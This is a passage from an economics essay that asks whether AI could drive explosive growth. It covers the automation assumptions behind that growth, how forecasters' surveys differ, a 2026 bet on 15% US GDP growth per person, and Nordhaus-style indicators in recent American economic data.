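Very fast growth requires fast automation, but not automation of the whole economy. In the task model with a steady labour share, machines must take over 5% to 7% of the remaining human tasks each year for the economy to grow 10% a year. That is three to four times the measured rate since 1950. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% without any new automation of physical work. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that partial automation could produce double-digit growth for decades before the remaining human tasks slowed it down. That is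 possible, but only if displaced workers move to the scarce tasks and investment grows fast enough.

The assumption that spending on automated work will continue is harder to satisfy for long. With σ below 1, the share of spending that goes to such work shrinks as its products get cheaper, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. So this assumption limits how long a boom can last more than how fast growth can be at its peak.

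The stronger objection to the assumption about buyers and investment is that the investment would be hard to pay for. Growth of 10% would require saving 45% of output. Some East Asian countries have come close to that rate, but the United States has not. A lack of customers is a weaker objection. It could cause a recession, but firms that expect high returns create demand by investing.

Cyberattacks would have to be extraordinarily destructive to slow growth substantially. In the baseline economy with AI workers priced at a tenth of a year's output, growth is 21% a year. Attacks that destroyed 2% of all capital every year would reduce it to 19%, and growth would fall below 10% only if they destroyed more than 11% a year. Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks themselves, by leading banks, hospitals and power companies to adopt AI slowly.

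A decade of fast growth does not require explosive progress in technology. Faster research contributes almost nothing to the extreme scenario by 2030. It matters more afterwards, because growth from spreading existing AI fades once AI has spread. It could also matter earlier if AI research helps bring about the fast automation in the first assumption. AI can already do some remarkable research, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but a theorem raises TFP only when somebody applies it.

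Double-digit growth for a few years therefore needs only three of the five assumptions: fast automation, strong spending on its products and a great deal of capital. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of holding, these three would all hold with a probability of 51%, compared with 33% for all five. The assumptions are not independent, though, because rapid automation would itself raise returns and attract investment.

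Erdil and Besiroglu make the opposite mistake when they examine nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that none decisively rules it out. If each objection independently had only a 10% chance of being right, there would still be about a 61% chance that at least one of them would stop explosive growth.

### How forecasters divide

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035 and sorted them into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Double-digit predictions are common among the insiders. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) points out that the groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that the disagreement comes more from different beliefs about the world than from different beliefs about AI. Moll and Imas offer another explanation, that people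 who watch AI transform their own work may assume the rest of the economy is changing as fast.

Surveys show much less disagreement than the compendium does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was that AI would advance substantially by 2030 and GDP would grow by 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated the result as a puzzle in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). This may be partly because the AI company staff who publish growth forecasts are unusual among their colleagues, and because a median doesn't show the extreme forecasts.

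How researchers ask also matters. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the inputs to a growth forecast rather than growth itself. The median answers were that AI would match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40% of the work it could do, and that it would cut the time for suitable tasks by about a third. Putting these answers into the model gives results close to the substantial scenario, in which growth reaches 5.4%. Either the public underestimates the growth its own expectations imply, or the model overstates how much AI use raises output.

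Vague questions make agreement look stronger than it is. In its poll *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center, a University of Chicago research centre, asked panels of American and European economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in growth. Economists who expected growth to rise by one percentage point and those who expected ten could both agree.

### A bet on 15% growth

People who bet on a forecast have to define their terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho made in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. AI systems are not counted as part of the population.

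MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At odds of four to one, a bettor who cares only about expected winnings should take the fast-growth side if the probability of fast growth is above 20%, and the other side if it is below.

The true break-even probability is probably higher for people betting on fast growth, because they would win when everybody is richer. Suppose the boom makes a winner 50% richer and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2. Each dollar won is then worth 44% as much as a dollar today, and the bet is worth taking only if the probability of fast growth is above 36%. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, so this adjustment matters less for him. The sums are also too small, and the bettors too few, for the odds to represent expert opinion.

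Even a large boom could miss the threshold. Growth of 10% a year from 2027 to 2033 would almost double income per person, and Moll and Ho would still win. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would just pass the threshold, since its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary annual rate of 16.6%. Bryan Caplan describes an older bet with a higher threshold and a longer period in *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It. Matthew Barnett wins that bet against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043.

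### Signs in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy is nearing a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. If machines could easily replace other inputs, rapid progress in computing should change economic data well before growth exploded. Productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and capital should grow faster than output, with computers and software becoming a larger part of the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

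The latest American figures are mixed.

| Sign | What to expect before a take-off | Latest American figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Well above 2% | 1.5% a year in the second quarter of 2026, first estimate |
| Productivity growth | Keeps speeding up | Higher in recent years, mostly for reasons older than generative AI |
| Capital's share of private business income | Keeps rising | 42% in 2023, against an average of 35% since 1950 |
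| Computers' share of business income | Rises | About 3.0%, down from 4.3% around 2000 |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | Grows much faster than GDP | Estimated $755 billion in 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025 |
| Inflation-adjusted interest rates | Rise | Around 2% on ten-year government bonds in 2025 |

Productivity is the most direct test, but it is slow. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In late November, Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for the productivity boom. Some firms are already benefiting, though. Import AI reports that in an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, those that learned how to build AI into their business did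 meaningfully better than the rest. The mid-2026 estimates of AI use imply a total TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4%, which would be almost impossible to see in national figures, so the lack of a visible gain there is weak evidence about 2030.

Capital's rising share of income fits the prediction, but the rise began long before modern AI and could also reflect market power or globalisation. The speed of the change is more informative. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

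Investment is the strongest evidence for fast growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that spending by the five companies could reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all American private fixed investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate how much growth would justify spending on this scale. Their scenarios add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. But these estimates show what investors would have to believe, and investors could be wrong, as they were about their returns from railways and the dotcom boom. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, so part of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing.

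Low interest rates need not contradict the investment figures. Bond buyers as a group cannot be confident of a boom, but they could still think one is fairly likely. If savers with η at 2 were certain that their consumption growth would rise from 2% to 10% a year, they would demand a return 16 percentage points higher before lending, and rates have not risen nearly that much. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because people value safe assets more when the future is so uncertain. A rise that small is easy to miss among everything else that affects interest rates. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points.

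The forecasts should differ in the amount of work done with AI before they differ in GDP. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same point and find that most of the divergence in output comes after 2027, while AI use diverges sooner.

| Share of labour tasks done with AI | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
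| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

The starting figure is rough. It combines records of how people use Claude, with assistance counted at half weight, and a government survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Repeating the same measurement every few months would still help tell the paths apart. A share that doubled every year would be close to the substantial path, while a fivefold increase by the start of 2028 would point to the extreme path.
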